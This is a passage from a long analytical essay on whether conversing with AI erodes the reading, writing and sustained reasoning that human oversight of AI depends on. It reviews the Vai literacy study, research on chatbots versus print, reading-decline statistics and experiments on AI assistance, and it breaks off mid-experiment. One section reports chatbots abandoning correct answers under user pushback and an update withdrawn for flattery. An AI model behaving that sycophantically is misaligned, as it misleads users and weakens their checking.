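To separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, researchers needed people who had learned to read without going to school. Scribner and Cole found them among the Vai of north-western Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it. They passed it on without schools or professional teachers, and learning it didn't involve mastering a body of knowledge unavailable by word of mouth. According to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Spinuzzi's (2018) summary of their 1981 book, Scribner and Cole planned the fieldwork, which ran from 1973 to 1978, with Luria's expedition in mind.

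Earlier work had the same problem as Luria's. In the 1960s, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield compared Wolof children in Senegal who went to school with Wolof children who didn't. The schoolchildren sorted pictures more flexibly and explained their sorting better, and Greenfield took this as a sign of abstract thinking that written language encourages. But schoolchildren do many things in school besides reading, so literacy may not explain the difference.

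In the first stage of the Vai study, more than 700 adults answered questionnaires and took tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like the ones behind Greenfield's and Olson's theories. People with more years of schooling did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all.

Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that literacy makes people better at analysing language. They asked people to define words, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, reason from a syllogism, and separate the name of a thing from the thing. Vai readers did slightly better on only some of these tasks, such as explaining a grammatical error. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated with one another, which counts against the idea, because a general awareness of language should have raised scores on all of them.

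For the third stage, Scribner and Cole stopped borrowing laboratory tests and observed how Vai people used the script. Script users each wrote between one and forty letters a month. They kept business ledgers, and recorded who had given what at a funeral, because the family would have to reciprocate. A few kept diaries or wrote family histories. Scribner and Cole worked out what skills these activities required and designed tasks that needed the same skills in a new setting.

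For a task based on letter-writing, the researchers used very little speech to teach people a simple board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. Each person then explained the game, without the board, to someone who had never seen it, and dictated a letter explaining it to someone far away. Men who could read Vai gave much more of the necessary information, both in the letter and face to face. They also nearly always began by saying what kind of thing they were going to describe, as a good Vai letter does.

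The other task was based on reading the Vai script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though tone changes a word's meaning. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. The researchers played recordings of a speaker saying Vai sentences broken up either into words or into single syllables. Readers of the script had no advantage when the sentences were broken into words, but advanced readers understood the sentences broken into syllables better than everyone else, including less practised readers.

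The listening result is especially informative because the Vai readers' advantage appeared only on the kind of sentence that drew on what they had practised. People weren't assigned at random to learn the script, so the readers might have been brighter or more attentive to begin with. But a brighter group should have done better on both kinds of sentence, unless the easier kind was too easy to show a difference.

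The 1981 book also reports that Vai people who had learned to recite the Qur'an in Arabic were better at remembering lists that grew by one item at a time. Students memorise verses in a similar way.

So writing did give people skills they could use away from the page, which is the part of premise 2 that the weak claim couldn't guarantee. But those skills were narrow. Vai readers showed no measurable gain in abstraction or verbal reasoning, and every task had some high scorers who couldn't read, including the tasks where readers had the largest advantage.

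The study refutes the literacy thesis's strong claim about individuals by showing that a man can read and write for decades without getting better at the reasoning tests that literacy is supposed to help with. It is often treated as refuting the whole thesis, but it is much weaker evidence against Goody and Watt's historical claim. Scribner and Cole recognise this when they distinguish what literacy did over the course of history from what it does to one person. A Vai reader had letters, ledgers and some copybooks, but no rival histories of his own people to compare and no tradition of writing criticism of them.

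Scribner and Cole think the skills a person gains from a script depend on what the person uses it for. They suggest that analysing a text critically might strengthen certain kinds of analysis, while learning the same text by heart probably wouldn't. In a society where writing has many varied uses, its effects on a person could start to look like a general ability. They didn't test this, because the Vai used writing for too few purposes.

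### The critics and the replies

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists from the 1980s turned away from treating literacy as a technology with its own effects and began to focus on its social settings. Brian Street, whose names for the two approaches stuck, called the older one the "autonomous" model because it treats literacy as working by itself in any setting. His own "ideological" model treats reading and writing as something people do for particular purposes and under particular authorities. In the 1970s, Street had lived in an Iranian village where men who had learned to read in a Qur'anic school also used the skill to keep accounts for the fruit trade.

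Ruth Finnegan, who had studied storytelling among the Limba of Sierra Leone, found that people without writing could be highly reflective about language and composition. *On Goody, his critics, and beyond* (Ungureanu, 2013) reports that by 1999 she wanted to drop the question of a general divide between oral and literate cultures, because reading and writing vary too much from place to place. Postill summarizes another anthropologist, Maurice Bloch, as calling Goody's thesis Eurocentric and deterministic.

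The historian Harvey Graff disputed a different part of the thesis. In *The Literacy Myth* (1979), he used records from nineteenth-century Canadian cities to show that learning to read improved poor people's prospects much less than reformers had promised, because class, ethnicity and sex mattered more. His finding is about jobs and status, so it bears on reasoning only indirectly, by suggesting that literate people may do well for reasons that have little to do with literacy.

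In *Olson on literacy*, Halverson (1991) examined Olson's claims that literacy produced self-sufficient prose, the ability to tell data from interpretation, and a vocabulary for talking about language. Halverson concluded that these claims lacked the evidence and coherence to show that literacy had any significant cognitive consequences.

Goody didn't answer his critics until 2000, when few anthropologists were still paying attention. Ungureanu, who defends him, thinks the critics had partly misread him. Goody's studies mostly compare particular societies and describe differences of degree, such as that a religion with scriptures tends to be less local than one without. He had also written in 1986 that he didn't mean to choose between material and ideological explanations, and that writing belonged to both. He was interested in how institutions change over centuries, which a test of individual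 villagers can't measure.

This reply is fair, but it means Goody's thesis explains less about any particular person. If writing affects reasoning through libraries, courts and schools over hundreds of years, a citizen might get most of the benefit without reading much herself, as long as others do.

Olson conceded more. By 1994 he was presenting literacy as learning to take part in a tradition of reading, including its ideas about how to interpret a text, as well as learning the letters. He later described the literacy hypothesis as a "bold claim" that new means of communication were largely responsible for cognitive and social change.

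The critics are right about the strong claim, but some of them wrongly treat evidence that literacy is social as evidence that it has no effect on the mind. Vai letter-writing was as social as any practice Street described, with its own etiquette and purposes, and it also made people better at explaining a board game.

### Later evidence

Psychologists have since used better equipment to study adults who can't read. Falk Huettig and Ramesh Mishra reviewed this work in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (2014) and concluded that learning to read affects cognition well beyond the processing of written words.

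Some of the firmest evidence concerns the sounds of speech. In an experiment in Portugal, adults who had never learned to read found it very hard to take the first sound off a made-up word, while adults from the same area who had learned late in life could usually do it. Both groups had missed school as children, so this comparison comes closer to isolating literacy than Luria's did. In India, Mishra, Huettig and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they listened to sentences and looked at pictures. Skilled readers looked towards the right object before the speaker named it, while people who read poorly looked only when they heard the name. But the skilled readers were university students and the others had on average about two years of schooling, so schooling could also explain the difference, as it could in Luria's work.

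These effects are real and extend to how people hear and predict speech, but judging an argument is a very different skill. A person can be excellent at removing sounds from words and still be very poor at noticing that a report leaves out the cost of the old scheme.

*Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?* (2015), a British twin study by Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Robert Plomin, comes closer to measuring reasoning. It used data from 1,890 pairs of identical twins tested at ages 7, 9, 10, 12 and 16. Identical twins who grow up together share their genes and home, so these can't explain why one reads better than the other. Ritchie and colleagues examined whether the twin who read better at one age scored higher on intelligence tests at a later age, after allowing for differences that already existed between the twins. In several comparisons, that twin did, and the advantage wasn't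 confined to verbal tests.

This is the best evidence that learning to read helps general reasoning, and it is better than anything Luria or the classicists had. It isn't conclusive, because one twin may have had a better teacher or a long illness, which could have affected reading first and other abilities later. All the children also went to school, so the evidence shows only what better reading adds to schooling. That may be why it seems to disagree with the Vai results. A child who reads well in a British classroom can learn from textbooks and apply that learning to hard problems, whereas people who could read Vai mostly had letters to read.

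The twins' later differences in intelligence weren't explained by how much each of them read, which counts somewhat against premise 2. If the benefit comes from reading *well* in childhood, an adult who reads fewer books than she used to may not lose much of it.

### The practices that seem to matter

The strong claim has not held up, because people who can't read can still reason, and being able to read doesn't automatically make someone reason better. The weak claim has held up fairly well. A written record lets people compare what somebody says now with what he said before, and nobody in the debate has given a good reason to think that memory works equally well for this. Premise 2 depends on a claim between these two, that working with text changes people in ways they can use elsewhere. That is true in some cases, but the improvement is mostly limited to what people practise and things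 close to it.

The evidence that schooling improves reasoning is stronger than the evidence that writing does. In Liberia, schooling raised general reasoning scores but Vai literacy did not, and Luria gave schooling much of the credit for changes in reasoning in Central Asia. Scribner and Cole suggest that this is because pupils get a lot of practice in treating a single problem as one of a type. Much of that practice happens on paper, but some of it happens when a teacher asks a pupil to explain her answer. Scribner and Cole thought that both essay writing and spoken exercises might help teach analytical reasoning. They also pointed out that people who can't read may already be skilled at dispute and hypothetical reasoning.

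So premise 2 needs rewording. People seem to build these capacities by doing particular things with texts and arguments, such as comparing two accounts, working out what follows from a premise, or writing for a reader who will object. Most start doing this at school. Reading and writing are too broad a category, because they include copying out a recipe.

If those practices lapsed, the ordinary statistics might not show it. A country's literacy rate could stay near 100% while hardly anyone there compared two accounts of the same event. The records and their contradictions would still exist, but the contradictions would go unnoticed about as easily as the two sons missing from later accounts of the Gonja founder. Children would probably lose more than adults, because nearly all the evidence of an effect comes from people learning a skill.

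The narrowness of the Vai results is also partly reassuring. If skills transfer only to similar tasks, giving up novels or handwritten letters might barely affect a person's ability to check an AI system's work. By the same reasoning, though, a good general education wouldn't make someone a good overseer unless it included practice at something like checking.

These studies offer hardly any support for the other half of premise 2, that people maintain these capacities by reading and writing. Luria, Scribner and Cole compared adults who had acquired a skill with adults who hadn't, and Ritchie and colleagues followed their participants only to age sixteen. None of them tracked people who had learned to analyze arguments in writing and then stopped doing so for years.

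## How talking with an AI differs from reading, and whether it replaces it

Premise 3 is that conversation with AI is replacing reading and writing. A typed chat involves both, so the important question is whether it includes the narrower practices that seem to build the three capacities, such as comparing two accounts or writing for a reader who will object. Counting words would not answer this question, because the answer depends on how a chat differs from a page.

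### Speech, print and chat

| | Face-to-face speech | Printed text | Typed conversation with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the words stay fixed? | No | Yes | Each reply does, but asking again brings different words |
| Do others see the same words? | Only the people present | Yes | Usually only the user |
| Is there a named author? | The speaker | Usually | A company and a product, but no person |
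| Does it answer back? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who decides the order? | The speakers together | The author | Mostly the user, one question at a time |

Typed chat keeps one of print's main advantages, because users can reread a reply. They can also save it and compare it with later replies. But a colleague who asks the same question will get different wording. According to an essay excerpted by Longreads, books will also come to vary from reader to reader, as people ask AI for abridgements and switch between versions to suit themselves.

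The chat's privacy probably matters more for oversight. An outside researcher could notice the invented citations in Deloitte's study because the study was public. If a chatbot gives the same citations to one official in a private chat, only that official can catch them.

An overseer reading AI-written text also has no author to ask. The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, calls such texts "literally unauthorized", since no living person is answerable for the words. Gunkel doesn't mind this, because he thinks readers have always made the meaning of a text themselves and the authority of authors was a social invention. That may be true of novels, but an overseer who knows who wrote down a figure can phone that person to ask where it came from, or look up what they have got wrong before.

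In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent, but that if someone questions them, "they always say only one and the same thing" (in the translation Gunkel quotes). A chatbot largely avoids this problem. A tenant who can't follow a clause in her lease can ask one what the clause means, say that she still doesn't follow, and ask for an example.

Contradictions are easier to spot in a text because its wording stays the same, as Goody and Watt argued. A chatbot can defend a doubtful claim it has made in new words each time, and the defence isn't an independent check because it comes from the same system as the claim.

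A conversation also follows the user's questions rather than the order of the document. Someone who questions a chatbot about a consultants' report learns the answers to the questions he thought of, and he has to think to ask what is missing. If he read the report from front to back, he would come to the section on costs, or might notice that there isn't one.

Conversation is sometimes better than reading for noticing missing information. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. When the restaurant's inspection grade was withheld, people who got the information through a conversation were more likely to mention the grade than people who saw a Yelp-style listing. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it. An unanswered question is presumably harder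 to overlook than a missing line in a list.

### Whether this is a return to speech

Several essayists think people are returning to the habits of cultures without writing. The journalist Joe Weisenthal told Derek Thompson, in *The Obscure Media Theory That Explains '99% of Everything'*, that communication now resembles conversation even when people type it. Andrey Mir, in *The digital age's reversion to pre-literate communication*, calls the result "digital orality". He argues that print gave people fixed texts with an author and a set order, and drew readers away from their surroundings into contemplation, while digital media put them back into a flow of events, where they exchange messages on impulse.

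These writers rely on Walter Ong, whose work doesn't quite support them. By "secondary orality" he meant electronic speech, such as radio. Marz points out that in a 1996 interview Ong said online writing reaches people through the eye and so is "not directly oral at all". He had tried calling it "secondary literacy", a term that fits typed chat better.

Mir answers that his argument never depended on voice. In The Spectator's *Are we becoming post-literate?*, he tells the journalist Katherine Dee that people will keep typing to AI systems because typing is private and easy to store and share, but that typed exchanges are still hasty. Dee disagrees and expects voice to replace the written word altogether. If she is right, chat will lose the advantage of rereading and become much more like speech.

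Marz is right about the medium, and Mir is right that people can write as carelessly as they talk. But Mir's description fits social media better than it fits chatbots. A group chat moves on without anyone who stops to think, whereas a conversation with a chatbot doesn't continue until the user replies. The format lets a user spend an hour on a reply and check it against two other documents before sending it, though most people probably don't.

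AI is a minor part of the broader post-literacy argument. In *The dawn of the post-literate society*, the critic James Marriott (2025) credits the spread of reading in the eighteenth century with much of the Enlightenment and the growth of democracy, and argues that smartphones are now undoing it. He mentions AI only briefly, in a list that begins with short videos and computer games. Horowitch (2026) makes a similar case in *The End of Reading Is Here*, an essay in The Atlantic, and turns to AI late in the piece, as a threat to writing more than to reading. She argues that people find out what they think by writing, so a tool that removes the difficulty of writing also removes the learning.

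Daily Nous' *AI and the Ecological Accomplishment of Literacy* describes an argument by the writer and teacher Jac Mullen that applies directly to AI. Mullen distinguishes what literacy lets people do from how it gradually changes them. People put up with years of schooling because writing let them store words and find them again, and AI systems now offer much of that to anyone who can talk. But habits such as long abstract reasoning were side effects of practicing reading and writing. Because people didn't choose literacy for the sake of those habits, they may not protect them when something easier comes along.

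The argument about incentives is good, and it would explain how people could give up something valuable without deciding to. But it depends on the side effects of reading being real and general, and the Vai evidence suggests that they are narrower than Mullen thinks, unless schooling comes with the reading.

### Arguing with someone who gives way

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give reasons to think that conversation might be better than solitary reading. In their 2011 paper *Why Do Humans Reason?* and their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, they argue that reasoning evolved to help us persuade other people and judge their arguments. If so, we would expect people to be biased and rather lazy when making their own case, and much more demanding when hearing someone else's.

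Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4.

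In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The discussion itself must have helped, because if each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, only about 40% of groups that size would include someone who could solve it alone.

Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this laziness more directly in 2016. They had people give reasons for their answers to logic problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as though another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't spot the trick rejected their own argument.

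If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should judge a chatbot's argument better than they judge their own, since it is somebody else's. But this benefit comes when people disagree and still want the right answer. When everyone in a discussion already agrees, they tend to give one another more reasons for what they believe and become more confident.

Chatbots have often failed to meet that condition. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported in 2023 that AI assistants frequently abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering. A chatbot that gives way whenever the user pushes back resembles the like-minded group. It is arguably worse, because a user who has "won" an argument may think his view has survived a test.

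Developers can reduce this tendency through training, and a user can get a good case against his position by asking for one. But a colleague who thinks the consultants' report is nonsense will say so unprompted, and will still think so tomorrow. A chatbot doesn't reliably press a disagreement on users who aren't looking for one.

### The same words in a different form

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people that tested whether presenting information as a conversation changes how well people judge it. The wording of the passages stayed the same and only the form changed. Some people read them as encyclopedia entries, others watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, and others heard them from a voice assistant. The passages covered several topics,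 and half contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Each person rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable the passages were.

In both experiments, people were worse at telling sound passages from faulty ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them as an encyclopedia entry. With the typed chatbot, they did about as well as with the encyclopedia entry in the first experiment and worse in the second. Labels such as "ChatGPT" and "Wikipedia" made no difference. People reported equal effort in every format, but they had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they used the chatbot or the voice assistant.

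This was an early result. The participants watched what looked like a conversation but couldn't ask the chatbot anything, so the experiments didn't test the feature that makes a conversation useful.

A later experiment supports part of it. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gave 405 people in Poland four short health texts, two of them false. One of the false texts claimed that most people with high blood pressure need no medication. People found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an online article, which suggests that the conversational form matters at least as much as any special trust in machines. However, the experiment used only four texts, and most of the participants were young women.

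The harm is harder to find when people actually use the chatbot. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a static text and a set of links for helping people in three countries tell true claims from false ones. The chatbot group improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation over a control group, while the other two groups showed no reliable gain. The chatbot's lead over the static text was small enough to be due to chance. All three methods made people less willing to share false claims. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who looked into a debated topic trusted what they found about equally whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

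The form of a typed chat may make people a little less wary, and being able to question the AI may make up for that. The evidence against voice is somewhat stronger, and research on listening helps explain why. Virginia Clinton-Lisell's 2022 meta-analysis of 46 studies, *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes*, found no reliable difference overall between reading and listening comprehension. But readers did better when they could go at their own pace, and when the questions required inference rather than recall. Listening is probably fine for someone who only wants the gist of a report, but an overseer needs to go at their own pace and draw inferences.

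### How much reading had already gone

The most often quoted figures on the decline of reading come from the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to list everything they did the day before. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025) analysed 236,270 responses and found that the share of Americans who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Nearly all of that decline came before ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022. Bone and colleagues also cite a survey of American 17- and 18-year-olds, in which the share who read a book or magazine every day fell from 60% in the late 1970s to 16% by 2016.

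Smartphones don't fit the timing very well either. The journalist David Wallace-Wells reports in *Is This What a Post-Literate Era Looks Like?* (2026) that, according to the same survey, Americans read for an average of 21.9 minutes a day in 2003, 18.3 in 2010 and 16.2 in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the fall had happened by 2010, several years before smartphones were widely adopted, which Marriott dates to the mid-2010s. Bone and colleagues put the 2023 figure at 16 minutes, so reading time barely changed between 2023 and 2025, when chatbots were spreading fastest.

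Wallace-Wells doubts that reading has collapsed. Most of the decline in reading time was among people aged 65 and over, whose reading fell from 58.5 minutes a day to 32.4. Americans aged 25 to 34 read slightly more in 2025 than in 2003. Pew found that 78% of adults surveyed in 2011 had read a book in the previous year, compared with 75% in 2025.

He is less convincing about a survey by the National Endowment for the Arts. He compares its figures of 56.6% of adults in 2002 and 55.6% in 2022 and concludes that little has changed, but the 2022 figure counts people who read *or listened to* a book. Bone and colleagues report that 49% of adults read a book for pleasure in 2022, down from 61% in 1992. Counting audiobooks seems to hide some of the decline.

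Both sides are partly right because they count different things. Fewer people read on any given day, but readers spend longer on it, an average of an hour and 37 minutes in 2023. Horowitch reports that a fifth of American adults did more than four fifths of the country's book reading last year. She also thinks Americans probably read more words than ever, in emails, captions and threads. None of these surveys measures the reading that oversight depends on most, since the time-use figures exclude reading for work or school.

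Test scores come closer to measuring skill. PISA, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests 15-year-olds around the world. The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which it equates to about a year and a half of learning. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports large declines on tasks that involve evaluating information, reflecting critically and combining several pieces of evidence. The OECD also found that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025.

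Premise 1 is about these skills, and their decline overlaps more with the spread of chatbots than the decline in leisure reading did. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, scores had been falling since about 2012, but about 14 of the 28 points were lost between 2022 and 2025, after the first half of the loss had taken seven years. By 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

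Chatbots could have contributed to that acceleration, but the results don't point to them in particular. According to Schleicher, the likely causes are screens crowding out deeper reading, less reading for enjoyment, and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 29 points in Denmark, didn't change in the United Kingdom and rose by 16 in Türkiye, although teenagers in all three could use much the same chatbots. Scores fell by 20 points among better-off students but only 4 among disadvantaged students. That would fit a cause that reached better-off homes first, which might or might not be AI.

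So people have been reading less, and teenagers read worse than before, but most of the change came before chatbots. This weakens premise 3 as an account of what has already happened. The decline is still a concern for oversight, because it means many people started using AI with less reading practice than their parents had.

### What people do after they adopt a chatbot

Browsing records can show more directly whether people stop going to the sources. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used data from a large American panel whose members let a company log the sites they visit. They identified 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, counting someone as an adopter once they had used one for three weeks in a row. They tracked each person's browsing for twelve weeks before and after adoption, and compared it with that of people who hadn't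 yet adopted one.

People who adopted chatbots visited more websites afterward, which suggests that chatbots did not simply replace the web. The increase shrank over time but lasted several weeks. Adopters' use of search engines rose briefly and then gradually fell, but the estimates are too noisy to show whether it ended up lower than before.

Gholami and colleagues also studied 226 people who installed recording software in their browsers in 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved one. Sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine included 20.8 different sites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about six for a chatbot alone. Much of that gap was due to differences in session length. After adjusting for length and for differences between people, combined sessions included about two more sites than search-only sessions, and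 chatbot-only sessions did not differ from search-only ones.

This is the best evidence against a simple version of premise 3, but it is limited. People may start using a chatbot just when they have a big question to research, and the question would then explain the extra sites they visit. Gholami and colleagues say their session results are descriptive, and they cite another study of the same panel that found that people searched less and visited some kinds of site less after adopting chatbots. The larger dataset covers people who adopted chatbots early, when the systems were much weaker. The data also count visits rather than time spent reading, so opening a court judgment for four seconds counts the same as spending an hour on it.

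The records also can't show whether talking with an AI replaced reading or added to it, because that depends on what people would otherwise have done. An official who asks for a summary of a report he would have read has replaced some reading, while a tenant who asks about a lease she would have signed unread has added some. Horowitch describes a Harvard student who found *A Clockwork Orange* so hard that they had ChatGPT "translate" it into easier language. That is a loss if the student would otherwise have struggled through the book, but it may be a small gain if they would have given up.

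Sometimes a chatbot replaces another shortcut rather than full reading. An article on Scroll.in notes that CliffsNotes study guides date from the late 1950s, and that by the middle of the twentieth century scientists could read an abstract before deciding whether to read the paper. An official who would have read only the executive summary loses little by asking a chatbot for a summary instead, provided the chatbot's summary is accurate.

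What people ask chatbots for is the best clue to how often AI might replace reading. Gholami and colleagues classified about two thirds of chatbot conversations as requests for information, and about a quarter of those, or roughly one conversation in six, asked for a summary or condensed version. These conversations are the most likely to have replaced reading, and some surely did. Most requests for information asked for an explanation, which people might once have looked for in a textbook chapter but might as easily have got from a friend.

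### Writing

Talking with an AI seems more likely to replace writing than reading. In about a third of the conversations, users asked the chatbot to create something, and a person who accepts a finished draft has not practiced writing it. Gholami and colleagues also cite studies showing that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, after ChatGPT came out. Programmers there had been writing explanations for strangers who could correct them, which is close to the kind of practice that seems to matter.

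Some of the writing that AI takes over never gave people much mental exercise. Marz draws on the literacy scholar Deborah Brandt, who argued in 2015 that employers had made writing a mass daily activity during the twentieth century, much of it in emails, slide decks and medical records. Someone who has already written dozens of polite reminders probably loses nothing by letting a chatbot draft the next one.

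People also write prompts, which Marz counts as a new type of writing. A careful prompt is somewhat like the letters of the Vai, whose writers got better at telling absent readers everything they needed to know. But a chatbot will usually produce something passable from a vague prompt, so a user can get by without learning to be clear.

Schoolwork is a greater concern, because students write essays mainly for the practice. In PISA 2025, students who said they didn't use AI to draft their writing assignments scored higher than those who said they did. So the students who most need the practice are more likely to have AI do the drafting. This doesn't show that drafting with AI made anyone worse, because weaker writers have more reason to ask for a draft.

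## Sustained reasoning: staying with a problem unaided

Premise 4 is that conversation with AI gives the three capacities too little exercise, so they weaken, and that the weakness lasts. Researchers have tested the first part of this premise for sustained reasoning, mostly by giving people an AI, taking it away and seeing how they do without it.

People can fail to work through a problem because they lack either the ability or the persistence. Suppose the official checking the consultants' promised savings has to work through eight linked sums. She may get stuck at the fourth because she doesn't know how to adjust a price for inflation, or she may know how to do all eight but stop at the fourth because the work is tedious and the total looks about right. A maths course would help only in the first case. The two causes are hard to distinguish because people who give up early get less practice,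 and people who expect to fail have less reason to keep going.

### Three experiments that took the AI away

The most direct test comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. Liu and colleagues had given the chatbot each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the correct answer. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could click a button to skip any problem, and they were paid the same however many they got right.

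People with the chatbot did better than the control group on the first 12 problems. On the last three, they solved fewer (57% vs. 74%) and skipped more (20% vs. 11%).

Part of that gap was an artefact of how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the chatbot. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with the AI. The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members, unlike the control group.

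The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues used the results to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the chatbot so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

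The third experiment used reading instead of fractions. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. In one test question, an analyst calculates that a new bus lane will slow most commuters down in its first year, and two economists argue that studies of this kind stop too soon. The right answer is that the economists would want to know whether the delays last. After five practice questions, the people who had lost the AI got 76% of the test questions right, compared with 89% for the controls.

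| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Test problems solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved, controls | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped, controls | 11% | 7% | 1% |

Each participant had three test problems, so the six-point gap in the second experiment is about a fifth of a problem per person. That is 0.20 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.36. The better of the two fraction experiments therefore shows an effect that is probably real but fairly small, and possibly tiny. The reading effect is larger, at 0.42, but it comes from far fewer people and has a wider range.

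Liu and colleagues treat the skip button as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. I doubt it is that clean.

A person may skip a problem because they can't see how to start it, and someone who has given up may type a careless guess, which counts as an attempt. Since skipped problems count as unsolved, the extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest comes from wrong answers.

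### Lost practice or lost skill

Some of the coverage went much further than the results. The experiments didn't measure anyone's brain, and the results don't show that the AI made people worse at fractions than they had been ten minutes earlier. Yet *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) described people "fumbling" once they lost the assistant.

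The controls did better partly because they had practised. They had worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves before the test, while many people in the AI group had mostly copied. The test also overlapped closely with the practice. Its first problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one of the practice problems in both fraction experiments, and its second contained 2/3 + 1/4 again. A control who had worked out in practice that this sum is 11/12 had already done part of two of the three test problems.

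People who had mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the test problems than on the three easy problems at the start. The harder test could explain this apparent decline. Each opening problem took one step, but two of the three test problems took several, so people who had learned nothing in between would be expected to score lower. The controls scored about the same on both, presumably because their practice made up for the harder questions.

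This reading still gives premise 4 some support, because too little exercise is the first step in that premise. But it fits never-skilling much better than deskilling, since someone who mastered fractions years ago has already had the practice that copying prevents.

Researchers would need other comparison groups to show that the harm is specific to AI. They could give some people a printed answer key and have others spend the ten minutes watching a video. If both groups then did as badly as the chatbot users, the harm would come from not practising, whatever the reason.

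The two groups also got different advice. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues "highly" encouraged the controls to use paper and pen and to take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Someone already working on paper is better placed to tackle (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) than someone who has been typing into a chat window. In the reading experiment, too, the researchers told only the controls to take their time. Some of the controls' greater persistence may come from following these instructions.

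Flat pay also makes the skipping harder to interpret. A participant who skipped the last three problems earned the same $3.40 and finished sooner, so skipping may reflect unwillingness to do fractions for no extra pay rather than an inability to stick at a problem when a job depends on it. But much everyday checking is unrewarded too.

Everyone also took the test within minutes of losing the chatbot, so they may have been annoyed or still expecting quick answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant replies change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments measured neither, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

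### Asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Main use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Controls, who had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

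People who asked for hints did about as well as the controls, and nearly all of the harm was among people who asked for answers. This doesn't prove that hints are safe and answers aren't, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and the groups may have differed from the start. People who didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more than the controls, although both groups had practised without AI, so the non-users were probably abler or keener to begin with.

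People who went straight for the answers may have been less motivated from the start. The groups' scores on the three easy opening sums didn't differ reliably, but those scores are a weak measure of how hard a person is willing to work. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers, which they can do with AI tutors designed to withhold solutions.

### Puzzles with help for sale

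A smaller experiment avoided the problem of flat pay by paying people for each logic puzzle they solved. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute period in which some could get help, then worked alone again for about eight minutes.

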